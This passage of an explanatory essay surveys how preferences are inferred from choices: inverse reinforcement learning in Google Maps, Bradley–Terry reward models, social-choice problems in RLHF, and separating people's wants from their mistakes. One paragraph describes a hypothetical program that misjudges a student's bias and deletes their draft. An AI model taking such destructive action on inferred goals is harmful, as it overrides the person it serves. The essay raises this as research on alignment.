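Economists and AI developers still disagree about what the randomness is. Economists assume that a driver who takes a slower route has a good reason that the observer can't see, such as a stop at a shop. In maximum-entropy IRL, she behaves randomly. Her route alone can't show which view is right, but developers of a navigation app would need to know whether the detour was a mistake in order to help her.

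### Learning routes for Google Maps

The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. They report that this improved route quality by 16 to 24% worldwide.

In the original study, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023), a suggested route counted as correct only if it exactly matched the route the traveller took. The study compared its method with a system that picked the fastest route after adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For driving, the share of exact matches rose from 42.8% to 49.6% worldwide, a relative gain of about 16%, so about half of drivers still took a route that differed somewhere from the suggested one. The 24% figure is for mopeds and scooters, and comes from nine test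 cities because data for these vehicles were not available globally.

In the nine cities, the hand-tuned system matched 42.7% of car trips. IRL with a simple reward function, based on features such as travel time and road type, matched 45.5%. The best version, which combined a neural network with a separate parameter for every stretch of road, matched 50.3%. Some of these parameters corrected errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked one road as private because it has a gate, but the gate is never closed and drivers used the road. The model learned a large positive reward for that stretch. This improves the directions, but the estimate of what drivers like now includes a fact about the road.

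The choice of IRL method mattered much less. The best method beat the next best by only 0.4% for cars and 0.2% for two-wheelers. It assumes that drivers choose noisily among all routes over the next ten steps and then follow the single best route to their destination. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan similarly, thinking carefully about the next few turns and roughly about the rest.

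### Many rewards, the same behaviour

The identification problem is worse when choices come in sequences. From the probabilities of a driver's turns, we can infer only the differences between the Q values at each junction, and each Q value combines the immediate reward with the value of everything that follows. If we define the reward as the logarithm of the observed probability of each turn, the model fits her behaviour perfectly without explaining any of it.

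Suppose one reward function counts only minutes of travel. A second is the same except that it adds 5 units for turning towards a bridge and subtracts 5 for crossing it. As long as everyone who makes the turn also crosses the bridge, the two functions predict the same behaviour. If the city then rebuilds the junction so that the turn leads to a bypass, the second function still adds 5 units for the turn but never subtracts them, so it predicts too much traffic on the bypass. In 1999 Andrew Ng and colleagues showed that we can always alter a reward function in this way without changing the best behaviour, by giving each state any value we like, adding it on arrival and subtracting it on departure. They called this *potential-based reward shaping*.

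This matters because predicting behaviour in new conditions is a main reason to estimate rewards. Rawat and Rust mention a study in which economists used the inferred preferences of Danish car owners to simulate a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol. Denmark's car tax had changed so little that past data could not show directly how people would respond.

Economists usually solve the problem by assuming that they know the reward of one action in every state. In a study of people reading serialised fiction, for example, the reward for quitting the story was set to zero, and the appeal of the next episode was measured against it. If the assumption is wrong, the model will still fit the data perfectly but may make wrong predictions about new situations. Observing the same person in two sufficiently different environments can also, in theory, identify her rewards up to a constant,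 provided her tastes stay the same.

AI researchers have run into the same difficulty with robots. In one experiment that Rawat and Rust describe, a simulated four-legged ant learned to walk by imitating demonstrations, and researchers then disabled two of its legs. One method produced a reward that depended on how the original body moved, and the ant failed completely with it. A second method tried to separate the reward from the shaping terms, and the ant learned to crawl with that reward. This separation is guaranteed only if actions have predictable results and the reward depends on the state alone.

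### More than the absence of cycles

GARP only rules out certain cycles, so *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* recommends estimating a whole set of utility functions instead of one. The Bradley–Terry model produces a single set of scores because it assumes much more. It allows inconsistent choices, which GARP does not, but only if their frequencies follow a precise pattern.

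*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that Bradley–Terry scores fit choice probabilities exactly if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle of options. The customer picks ramen over sushi 75% of the time and sushi over the sandwich 60% of the time, so for scores to fit, she must pick ramen over the sandwich 82% of the time. If she picked it 70% of the time, her preferences would still rank the three options consistently, but no scores would fit them exactly.

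Developers fit the model anyway, and the best fit can put options in the wrong order. Consider a customer choosing between ramen, eight pieces of sushi and seven pieces of sushi:

| Comparison | Actual choices | Best Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| Ramen over eight pieces | 55% | 39% |
| Ramen over seven pieces | 55% | 71% |
| Eight pieces over seven | 95% | 79% |

She usually prefers ramen to either sushi lunch, and her choices contain no cycle. But if she makes each comparison equally often, the model gives the eight-piece sushi lunch the highest score, because it wins so many easy comparisons with the smaller sushi lunch. Without those comparisons, the model would rank ramen first. The ranking therefore depends on which pairs the developer collects.

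*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* points out that choices can pass the test and still reflect a habit, such as favouring short answers or familiar formats. Bradley–Terry scores can represent such a habit perfectly, and the reward model will learn it as if it were a considered preference.

### When comparisons run in circles

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that people's comparisons can form a cycle when different qualities dominate different comparisons. One answer may beat a second because it is clearer, the second may beat a third because it is more accurate, and the third may beat the first because it is friendlier. How often this happens within a single person is less certain, since longer cycles added almost nothing to the inconsistency that Dembo and colleagues measured in students.

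A single score cannot represent a cycle, so the *General Preference Model* gives each answer a position in space. In the simplest version, the answers are points on a circle, and the log-odds that one answer beats another are the sine of the angle from the first to the second. Three evenly spaced answers then form a cycle in which each beats the next about 70% of the time. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this approach to an older generalisation of von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory that also permitted cycles.

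Huang and colleagues found that this model cannot always represent an answer that should beat every member of a cycle, for instance because the others are all unsafe. For any fixed number of dimensions, some cycles leave no position for such an answer. Their model adds an ordinary score to the circular part, so that the score represents the overall ranking and the positions represent the cycles. It improved modestly on the earlier models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, by 1.23% in the example they highlight. It did especially well on questions with several equally good answers, but ties are not cycles, so this is weak evidence that cycles are common in real judgements.

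A developer who allows for cycles also needs a new training goal, because there may be no best answer. *Nash learning from human feedback*, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced, treats training as a game between two language models, which a model wins by writing the answer people prefer. The aim is to train a model whose answers win at least half the time against any opponent. If three answers beat each other in a circle with equal odds, the model should give each a third of the time. It should always choose an option that beats all the others, so this method would pick ramen for the customer in the table.

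## What do pooled comparisons without prices leave out?

The lunch customer had less money for sushi after each coffee she bought, so her purchases showed how much of one she would give up for the other. A rater gives up nothing when she picks the better of two chatbot answers, so the developer learns which answer she prefers but not what she would sacrifice to get it.

The developer needs this information because training that improves some answers often makes others worse. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, followed 100 held-out comparisons while they trained a language model with direct preference optimisation. The average fit improved, but it ended up worse than at the start for 27% of the comparisons, and the data contained no information about which prompts mattered more.

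### Ten dollars and one dollar

Suppose two models give different answers to only two prompts. One prompt asks about a dose of medicine and the other asks for a birthday message. Model 1 gives the better answer about the dose, and Model 2 writes the better message. Two users agree on all of this but have different amounts at stake:

| User | Value of the better dose answer | Value of the better message | Preferred model |
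|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | $10 | $1 | Model 1 |
| Ben | $1 | $10 | Model 2 |

When Anna and Ben label the answers, both choose Model 1's answer to the first prompt and Model 2's answer to the second. Their labels are identical, so a training method that uses only the labels must select the same model for both, which is the wrong model for one of them. Whitfill and Slocum use this argument to prove that no such method can always find the best model. More labels of the same kind would not help, because Anna's and Ben's would still match.

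The proof depends on raters comparing only answers to the same prompt. If we asked Anna and Ben whether they would rather have the better dose answer or the better message, Anna would choose the dose answer and Ben would choose the message. These replies are also just rankings, like a shopper's purchases, but they show which improvement each rater would give up to get the other. Ordinary labels don't record such choices. Asking raters for numbers is one way to get the missing information.

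If a user's preferences between models satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, a model's utility is the sum of the scores of its answers to each prompt. As before, adding a constant to every score for one prompt doesn't affect the user's choice of model. But multiplying only that prompt's scores by ten can reverse the choice. Labels without noise are consistent with any positive multiplier for each prompt.

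The Bradley–Terry model estimates how much better one answer is than another by assuming that people's choices are equally noisy on every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum object that the model therefore treats fixing an obvious spelling mistake as being as important as replacing dangerous medical advice with safe advice. Nearly everyone prefers the better answer in both cases, so the votes are equally lopsided.

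### Asking raters what they would pay

The proposed remedy is to ask each rater for the most she would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. The developer then fits scores whose differences match these amounts as closely as possible. Anna's scores would differ by 10 on the first prompt and by 1 on the second, so Model 1 would have the higher total.

Whitfill and Slocum hired five people, who gave more than 25,000 such amounts for pairs of chatbot answers. Naming an amount took them roughly 6 to 10% longer than giving an ordinary label. On a small set of shared examples, they agreed with one another about 67% of the time.

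In the most direct test, the two models differed on only three prompts, so labellers could also say which model they preferred overall. Across 401 trials, training on the amounts favoured the labeller's preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on ordinary labels. In the 48 trials where the two methods gave different results, the amounts led to an acceptable choice 92% of the time and ordinary labels 33%.

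A second test used the amounts to train a language model with 7 billion parameters. The model favoured the preferred answer in 51.6% of new comparisons, against 51.1% when trained on ordinary labels, and both are close to guessing. Weighting each comparison by the amount at stake raised these figures to 56.7% and 52.8%. On matters of style, ordinary labels did better, by 66.7% to 55.6%. We would expect this pattern if the amounts shifted training towards more important prompts, but the accuracies are too low for us to conclude much about a well-trained assistant.

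The labellers never paid the amounts they named, so they still gave up nothing. Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research in which stated and real payments did not differ much. But a labeller who wanted to influence a model could name a huge amount without having to pay it.

### A crowd is not a consumer

Whitfill and Slocum try to recover only the developer's preferences. Most comparison data, however, come from many people, and the usual method treats the differences between them as noise around one person's preferences. Economists call this single person a *representative consumer*, and they know the conditions under which a group behaves like one.

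Suppose one person always spends 20% of her income on coffee and another always spends 80%. If each has $50, they spend $10 and $40, a total of $50. If the first has $80 and the second $20, they spend $16 each, a total of $32. Prices and their combined income of $100 are the same in both cases. A single consumer with $100 would therefore face the same budget set both times and have no reason to cut her coffee spending from $50 to $32. Each person maximises a utility function, but no single utility function with a unique best bundle for each budget explains their combined purchases.

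The economist W. M. Gorman worked out in 1953 when this problem disappears. Total purchases depend only on prices and total income, however people divide that income, if everyone would spend an extra dollar in the same way. In symbols, it must be possible to write the highest utility that person i can reach as

aᵢ(p) + b(p) · mᵢ

where p stands for the prices and mᵢ for the person's income. The term aᵢ can differ between people, so one of them may always drink five more cups than another. But b must be the same for everyone. The two coffee drinkers violate this condition because one spends 20 cents of an extra dollar on coffee and the other 80. A rich and a poor household would also have to spend an extra dollar on exactly the same things, which is rarely plausible.

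### What one reward model learns from people who disagree

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes a reward model fitted to many people's comparisons as the utility function of a "mythical" user. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that this user ranks answers by their average win rate against the others, provided the model can give each answer any score and raters compare every pair equally often. This is a voting rule called the *Borda count*.

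Training stops changing the scores when each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, the scores and the actual win rates must put the answers in the same order. In the previous section's example, the eight pieces of sushi ranked above ramen because they won 70% of their comparisons on average and ramen won 55%.

With many raters, the Borda count tends to favour compromises. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with three equally large groups who read summaries:

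| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average utility but the highest Borda count. If people always chose the summary they liked better, medium would beat each of the others two to one. With the noise that the Bradley–Terry model assumes, medium wins only 50.3% of the time, which still ranks it first. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) warns that strong optimisation against the scores can turn such a small gap into a large change in what a model writes.

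Compromise is sometimes desirable, and Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But a minority may also have a good reason to care more. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and some of its answers mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Suppose 80 of every 100 users are well off and each lose 1 unit of utility by reading about a grant they cannot get, while the other 20 each gain 10. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 1.2 units, but 80% of the labels favor answers that leave it out.

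If the 20 students gained only 1 unit each, the labels would be the same, but mentioning the grant would lower average utility by 0.6 units. This is the same problem as Anna and Ben's, but with people instead of prompts. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited anonymous comparisons cannot always show which answer has the higher average utility.

Noise in people's choices gives some information about how strong their preferences are, but not enough to guarantee high average utility. Gölz and colleagues calculate how much average utility a method can lose in the worst case when each person makes one comparison. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, and people choose an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99.3% of the time. Then for any method, there is some population for which it achieves only about 40% of the best possible average utility, however many people take part.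 Nash learning from human feedback comes close to the best possible guarantee. RLHF can do much worse, especially when training keeps the model close to its starting point, as it usually does.

Mixing different kinds of judgement also affects reward models trained on real data. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, then tested them on prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained on all the comparisons scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons, but the second model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. When they estimated a range of scores for each answer and judged it by the bottom of its range, this error rate fell from 25% to 13%, with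 little loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

### Overruling majorities and unanimous raters

Combining rankings by majority vote can produce a cycle, even when each rater is consistent. Suppose three raters rank three answers as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. No single score can represent such a cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) points out that a reward model that distinguishes more finely between answers can fit worse in one respect, because it reveals more of these cycles.

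The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty goes beyond majority voting. Suppose a method turns any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking, always respects unanimous preferences, and ranks two options only by how people rank those two. Then it must always copy the same person's ranking. The Borda count avoids this by dropping the last condition, so an option's score depends on which other options are available. This is a problem for language models because they can produce many paraphrases of the same answer. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the number of paraphrases in the data can then affect which answer scores highest.

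We can still set two weaker requirements. If everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer should get the higher score. If the majority preferences contain no cycle, the scores should follow them. The Borda count meets the first requirement but not always the second. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that both can fail when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features of an answer, even if the developer finds the weights that best fit the data.

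An example adapted from *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows how a model can overrule unanimous raters. Every rater values a unit of warmth twice as much as a unit of detail. Compared with a plain answer, a detailed answer has 1 more unit of detail, while a warm answer has 0.1 units less detail and 0.1 units more warmth. Every rater therefore ranks the detailed answer first, the warm one second and the plain one last.

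Now suppose the squares of the weights on detail and warmth must add up to 1. The detailed answer appears in two of the three comparisons and differs greatly from the others, so the best fit has weights of about 1 for detail and 0.06 for warmth. The warm answer then scores below the plain one.

Disagreement between raters creates such a limit even when developers do not set one. When raters split over two answers, a large gap between the scores would make one side's choices look extremely unlikely, so the best fit keeps the gap small. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail if the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from a small neural network with bounded weights. For linear scores, they can restore unanimity under idealised conditions, in which the comparisons cover all combinations of features evenly, but the scores can still contradict the majority's preference.

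These are constructed cases, so they do not tell us how often real reward models make such mistakes. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measured this on data in which groups of five people had ranked four AI-written statements about a public question. They also tested a method that penalises violations directly:

| Preferences that linear scores reversed | Bradley–Terry | New method |
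|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 2.24% | 0.44% |
| Majority but not unanimous | 22.71% | 1.72% |
| All | 17.51% | 1.39% |

The method allows a small correction to each statement's score and looks for weights that need little correction and cause few reversals. With these corrections, the scores satisfy both requirements, except that no scores can match every majority preference in a cycle. The corrections were tiny, but they exist only for statements in the data, so the table counts the reversals that remain without them. The table covers the preferences used to fit the scores, so error rates on new statements could be higher.

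It is hard to object to respecting unanimous preferences, but respecting majority preferences is more debatable, because in the Pell Grant example the majority would remove information that a minority badly needs. A reward model that never overruled a majority would still lack information about how much was at stake for each person.

### Do the rich count for more?

Arrow's theorem applies to methods that use only rankings. Cardinal utilities can instead be added up, which Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, justify with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If a society's preferences satisfy the expected-utility axioms, and it is indifferent between two prospects whenever all its members are, then its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. The theorem does not set the weights. Since the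 unit of each person's utility is arbitrary, choosing the weights means deciding how one person's gains compare with another's.

A dollar matters less to someone who has many, so money is a flawed common unit for comparing people's preferences. Suppose two people have the lunch customer's utility function, but one has $100 to spend and the other has $1,000. An improvement that adds 0.1 to either person's utility is worth $9.52 to the first and $95.16 to the second. If they want different answers from a chatbot, adding up dollars favours the richer person, and it would take ten people like the first to balance one like the second. Levin and Milgrom raised the same problem about adding up compensating variations.

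The objection applies only when a developer pools amounts from different people. Anna's $10 and $1 come from the same budget, so they show which prompt matters more to her whether she is rich or poor.

Whitfill and Slocum assume that a dollar adds the same utility however much money a person has. This is a reasonable approximation for any one person when payments are a few dollars, but it doesn't imply that a dollar matters equally to a rich person and a poor one. They also divide each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely the amounts vary. This would remove the tenfold difference in the example, but also real differences in need. If low-income students had more at stake than other users on most questions, the division would shrink their amounts the most.

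A developer could instead give every rater the same number of tokens to spread across prompts. Raters would then have a budget, as shoppers do, and could not spend the same token on two prompts. Wealth would no longer affect a rater's influence, but someone who barely uses the chatbot would have as much influence as someone who depends on it. Raters could also gain by misrepresenting their preferences, for example by spending nothing on improvements they expect others to spend tokens on.

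Another approach avoids pooling everyone's preferences into one score. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a small set of reward models whose disagreements match those of the raters. If 70% of raters prefer one answer, reward models with about 70% of the total weight should prefer it too. The developer can then train a separate assistant on each reward model and let users choose between them, so people who like long summaries and people who like short ones can each pick an assistant that suits them.

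This does not work for decisions that affect many people at once, such as which patient receives a donated kidney. For these, Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximise a weighted sum of utilities while limiting the harm to any person or group. Such limits can protect a minority from large losses, but someone still has to choose the weights and decide how much harm is acceptable.

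## Can what people want be separated from their mistakes?

The methods in the last two sections treat a person's mistakes as random noise, which averages out over many choices. But a mistake she makes every time does not average out, and a model fitted to her choices will represent it as something she wants. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A model could correctly predict each time this person smokes and still be wrong about what they value.

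### Cake every day

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe behaviour as the result of a reward function, which contains everything the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into actions. The planner includes the person's skill, biases and weakness of will. An observer sees only the actions, not the reward function or the planner that produced them.

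Suppose a woman eats a slice of cake every day. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Reward for eating cake | Reward for skipping it | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake lover | 1 | 0 | Picks the best option |
| Anti-rational cake hater | −1 | 0 | Picks the worst option |
| Creature of habit who wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Eats cake regardless |

All three explanations predict that she will choose cake every day, so watching her for longer cannot rule any of them out. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour when given that reward function. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. Her choices are therefore compatible with any reward function, including one that gives cake no value.

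More data, even from new environments, would not help, because the theorem already assumes the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

The explanations also call for opposite kinds of help. An assistant that believed the woman loved cake would buy her more, and one that believed she hated it would hide it from her. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the assistant does, she might have a reward function under which its mistake is at least half as bad as the worst mistake possible.

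### Why simpler explanations do not win

Most people would dismiss the cake hater as far-fetched, and a natural way to justify this is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the explanation. Their argument then has three steps:

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can run one on the other to get the behaviour. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself.
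2. A programmer who has a description of the behaviour can turn it into any of the three explanations in the table with a few extra lines. For the cake lover, she gives one point to whatever the woman does in each situation and no points to anything else. For the cake hater, she reverses the points and the planner. For the creature of habit, she copies the behaviour into the planner. All three are therefore about as short as an explanation can be.
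3. A more sensible explanation might be that the woman likes cake, cares more about her health and gives in to temptation. If we reverse everything she wants and also reverse her planner, we get the same behaviour from a program of almost the same length. Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish what she wants from its exact opposite.

These steps hold only if the programming language can briefly express operations such as "take the largest" and "reverse the sign". Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the single character 0 and every other explanation is enormously long. Nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable, so Armstrong and Mindermann call these results semi-formal. Even small differences in length matter, because the standard way of favouring simplicity halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit. Still, there is no obvious reason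 why "choose the largest" should take fewer bits than "choose the smallest".

They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the three in the table. They argue that it has to specify how strong each of her biases is in each situation. For example, it has to explain why an arbitrary number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to draw a line between wants and mistakes, which people draw in different places. Even if the conjecture is false, Occam's razor still fails, because the sensible explanation would only tie with the other three.

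Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. It makes little difference if we count a program's running time as well as its length. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would rule out the three explanations in the table, but not a mixture in which she is a cake lover in some situations and a creature of habit in others.

The informal post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* makes the same point with a machine that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then presses another. The machine's behaviour doesn't show whether the outsider coerced it, freed it from an obligation or changed its tastes. One reader replied that we might as well ask about the preferences of a retractable pen. That is a fair objection to the example, but it doesn't help much with people, because we do think the woman with the cake wants something.

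Knowing how a person reaches a decision can help separate what they want from their mistakes. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker and can lose only if Bob holds two particular cards. He is unlikely to hold them, but he is playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be relying on his confidence. If we could see whether she was calculating odds or reading Bob's manner, we would know which she wanted. But to see this in a brain, we would first have to know what each step of the process stands for. We could also watch her play when she knows Bob's cards, but this only works if we assume that she acts sensibly once she knows the facts.

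### The useless remedy

False beliefs cause the same confusion as bad planning. Suppose a man will pay up to $20 for herbal drops that do nothing for his cold. He may value a quick recovery at $200 and believe the drops raise his chances by ten percentage points. He may value it at $2,000 and believe they raise his chances by one point. Or he may know they are useless and enjoy the taste. In the first two cases, his purchases reveal only the product of the value and the belief, which is $20. An assistant that assumed he wants the drops because he buys them would order more, when he would probably rather have something that works.

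Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, propose using bets to separate beliefs from preferences. Their method starts with a situation where there is little doubt about what someone wants. Suppose a person sees a fair coin land heads six times in a row and can then bet on the next flip. A correct bet on heads gives her a 55% chance of winning a dollar, while a correct bet on tails gives her only a 45% chance. She bets on tails. Assuming that she wants the dollar however the coin lands, she must believe that tails has a probability of more than 55%. This is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails is "due".

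Once we know about this mistake, we can use it to learn what she likes. After another six heads, she chooses to receive blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads, instead of the reverse. Since she expects tails, she must like blueberries more. We could explain her bets equally well by assuming that she makes no mistake and enjoys betting on tails after a run of heads, but then we couldn't infer from her choice which berries she prefers.

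The same method could work for the herbal drops. We could offer the man a bet on whether patients who take them recover faster than those who don't. If he accepts poor odds, he believes in the drops, and if he refuses generous ones, he probably buys them for some other reason. We have to assume that he wants to win money whether or not the drops work, which is much weaker than assuming that he is rational.

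Separating what people want from their mistakes is harder when they are wrong about their own future wishes. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, Kőszegi and Rabin describe an experiment in which long-term heroin addicts put a price on a future dose of a heroin substitute. Those who were not craving the drug then offered significantly less than those who were, although the dose was for the same future time. Kőszegi and Rabin conclude that even experienced addicts underestimate cravings they are not currently feeling, which suggests that teenagers who start smoking may do the same.

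### Modelling known biases

If a designer knows how people tend to go wrong, she can build the error into the planner. Evans and colleagues did this for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward d steps away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience.

Suppose k is 1 and a diner values a doughnut at 10 and a vegetarian meal at 16. When the doughnut shop is three steps away and the vegetarian café is five, the doughnut's discounted value is 2.5 and the meal's is about 2.7, so she sets off for the café. But her route passes the shop, and at its door the doughnut's value is 10 while the meal, still two steps away, has a discounted value of only about 5.3, so she goes in. A diner who foresaw this might take a longer route to avoid the shop.

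Their program takes routes like these and calculates how probable each combination of tastes, beliefs, impatience and noise is. In one test, a diner went to the doughnut shop twice and to the café once, by the longer route. A model without discounting inferred that she preferred doughnuts. The program gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café, and 54% of the 50 people who judged the same routes also thought she did.

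Both figures are close to an even split, and the margin of error on the second is seven percentage points, so the test is weak evidence that people reason in this way. In another experiment, participants did not know whether the diner had accurate information about the restaurants. They attributed her route to false beliefs or ordinary tastes more often than to temptation, and the program ranked the explanations similarly. But neither test can show that the program is right about what someone wants, because both compare it only with other people's guesses.

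A program can do harm if its designer assumes the wrong human bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. A program designed to account only for impatience might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

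### Learning biases from data

Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner by training a neural network to imitate how a person turns goals into actions. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, they had to assume something about the person, so they assumed that she plans in the same way in similar tasks. In one version they also gave the program her goals for some of the tasks, and in another they started by assuming that she was close to rational.

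They tested these methods on simulated people who moved around a grid looking for rewards. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or inconsistent over time, and each type came with and without random noise. The researchers scored each method by how much reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the goals the method had inferred:

| Method | Average share of the best possible reward |
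|---|---|
| Assume the person is rational | 67% |
| Assume the person is rational apart from noise | 80% |
| Learn the planner, knowing some goals | 90% |
| Learn the planner, starting near rational | 86% |
| Learn the planner with no such starting point | 3% |

The method in the last row was the best at predicting actions, even though the goals it inferred were nearly worthless. When the simulated person was rational, it predicted 72% of her moves on new grids, compared with 64% for the version that started near rational. As the theorem leads us to expect, a program can predict someone's actions well even when the goals it infers are entirely wrong.

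Learning the planner also loses some reward, because a neural network plans imprecisely. With a rational person, an exact planner recovered 98% of the possible reward and the learned planners about 87%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning the biases, but their detailed results are more favourable to learning. The exact planner, which assumed rational choice, did well even with biased people, as long as they were not noisy. With people who were rational apart from noise, it recovered only 9%, compared with about 91% for both learned planners. Averaged over every type of person, it recovered 72%, less than either learned planner. An exact planner is therefore better if its assumptions are roughly right, but much worse if they are wrong in certain ways.

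### People who are still learning

Some mistakes disappear with experience. A reader of *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* imagined a small child who is offered a cricket and a cupcake, eats the cricket and cries. By the fiftieth offer, the child reliably takes the cupcake and smiles. The change suggests that the child prefers cupcakes, even if we don't assume that the child was rational at the start.

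Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, prove what an observer can learn about the preferences of a person who finds out how rewarding each action is by trying it. The observer sees only her actions, and what he can infer from them depends on how she learns.

Suppose first that she is a *no-regret learner*, which means that the average amount she loses by not always taking the best action shrinks to zero. The observer can then find her best action by guessing that it is whatever she did last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from following his guesses is at most 1 more than hers. But no method can reliably recover the value of her other options. Someone who orders ramen every day may think everything else on the menu is just as good or much worse.

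An observer can learn more about a person's preferences if her choices stay somewhat noisy, following the logit formula, and her estimates of the rewards approach the truth. He can then infer how much she values each option, up to a constant, from how often she chooses it, and his average error shrinks towards zero. He needs to know how noisy her choices are, and the guarantee is weak for options she rarely picks. Similar guarantees for other measures of error are conjectured but not yet proved.

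The ramen customer reveals less because she has stopped making mistakes. These results also don't cover people whose mistakes persist. The man with the herbal drops gets over his cold whether or not he takes them, so he may never learn from experience that he is mistaken.

### Choices without a theory of mistakes

Economists face the same problem when they judge whether a policy makes people better off. They increasingly model both a person's welfare and the forces that lead her to make unwise decisions, as Rees-Jones (2024) describes in *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis*.

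Even if we assume that people are rational, their choices do not always show what they want. Kőszegi and Rabin consider someone who always shares with others when she can. She may be glad of the opportunity, or she may share only out of guilt and wish she had never been given the option. Both are consistent with perfect rationality. In their extreme example, a person always chooses cake over a painful death but would be happiest if someone imposed the death on her without a choice. None of her choices could show this. Asking whether she would like to have the choice does not help, because the question already gives her one. We rule out such preferences by common sense, which is an assumption we add to the evidence from her choices.

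In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008), Bernheim and Rangel try to judge welfare without asking why people choose as they do. By their criterion, x is better than y for a person if she never chooses y when x is available, in any situation that counts. If her choice between x and y depends on how they are presented, the criterion may not rank them.

In one of the endowment effect experiments, the median participant who already owned a coffee mug valued it at $7.12, while the median participant who was choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Suppose one person has both valuations, depending on how we ask. Either way, she prefers the mug to $2 and prefers $10 to the mug, so the criterion ranks the mug above $2 and below $10. Her choice between the mug and $5 depends on how we ask, so the criterion doesn't rank them.

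Bernheim and Rangel prove that their ranking never contains a cycle, provided the situations that count include a choice from every finite set of options. The ranking also never places an option above one that the person chose over it in one of those situations, and no other criterion with this property ranks more pairs.

But the criterion has trouble with consistent mistakes. If the man buys the herbal drops however the shop displays them, he unambiguously chooses them over keeping his money. An analyst can avoid this conclusion only by not counting the situations in which he buys them. Bernheim and Rangel allow such exclusions, for instance when a situation confuses or manipulates people, but want the analyst to justify them. An analyst who excludes too little may be left with so many conflicting choices that the criterion ranks almost nothing.

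### Is there a rational person inside?

Many behavioural economists go further than Bernheim and Rangel and try to reconstruct what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information and perfect self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Economists study the shell in detail but assume that the agent inside has consistent preferences.

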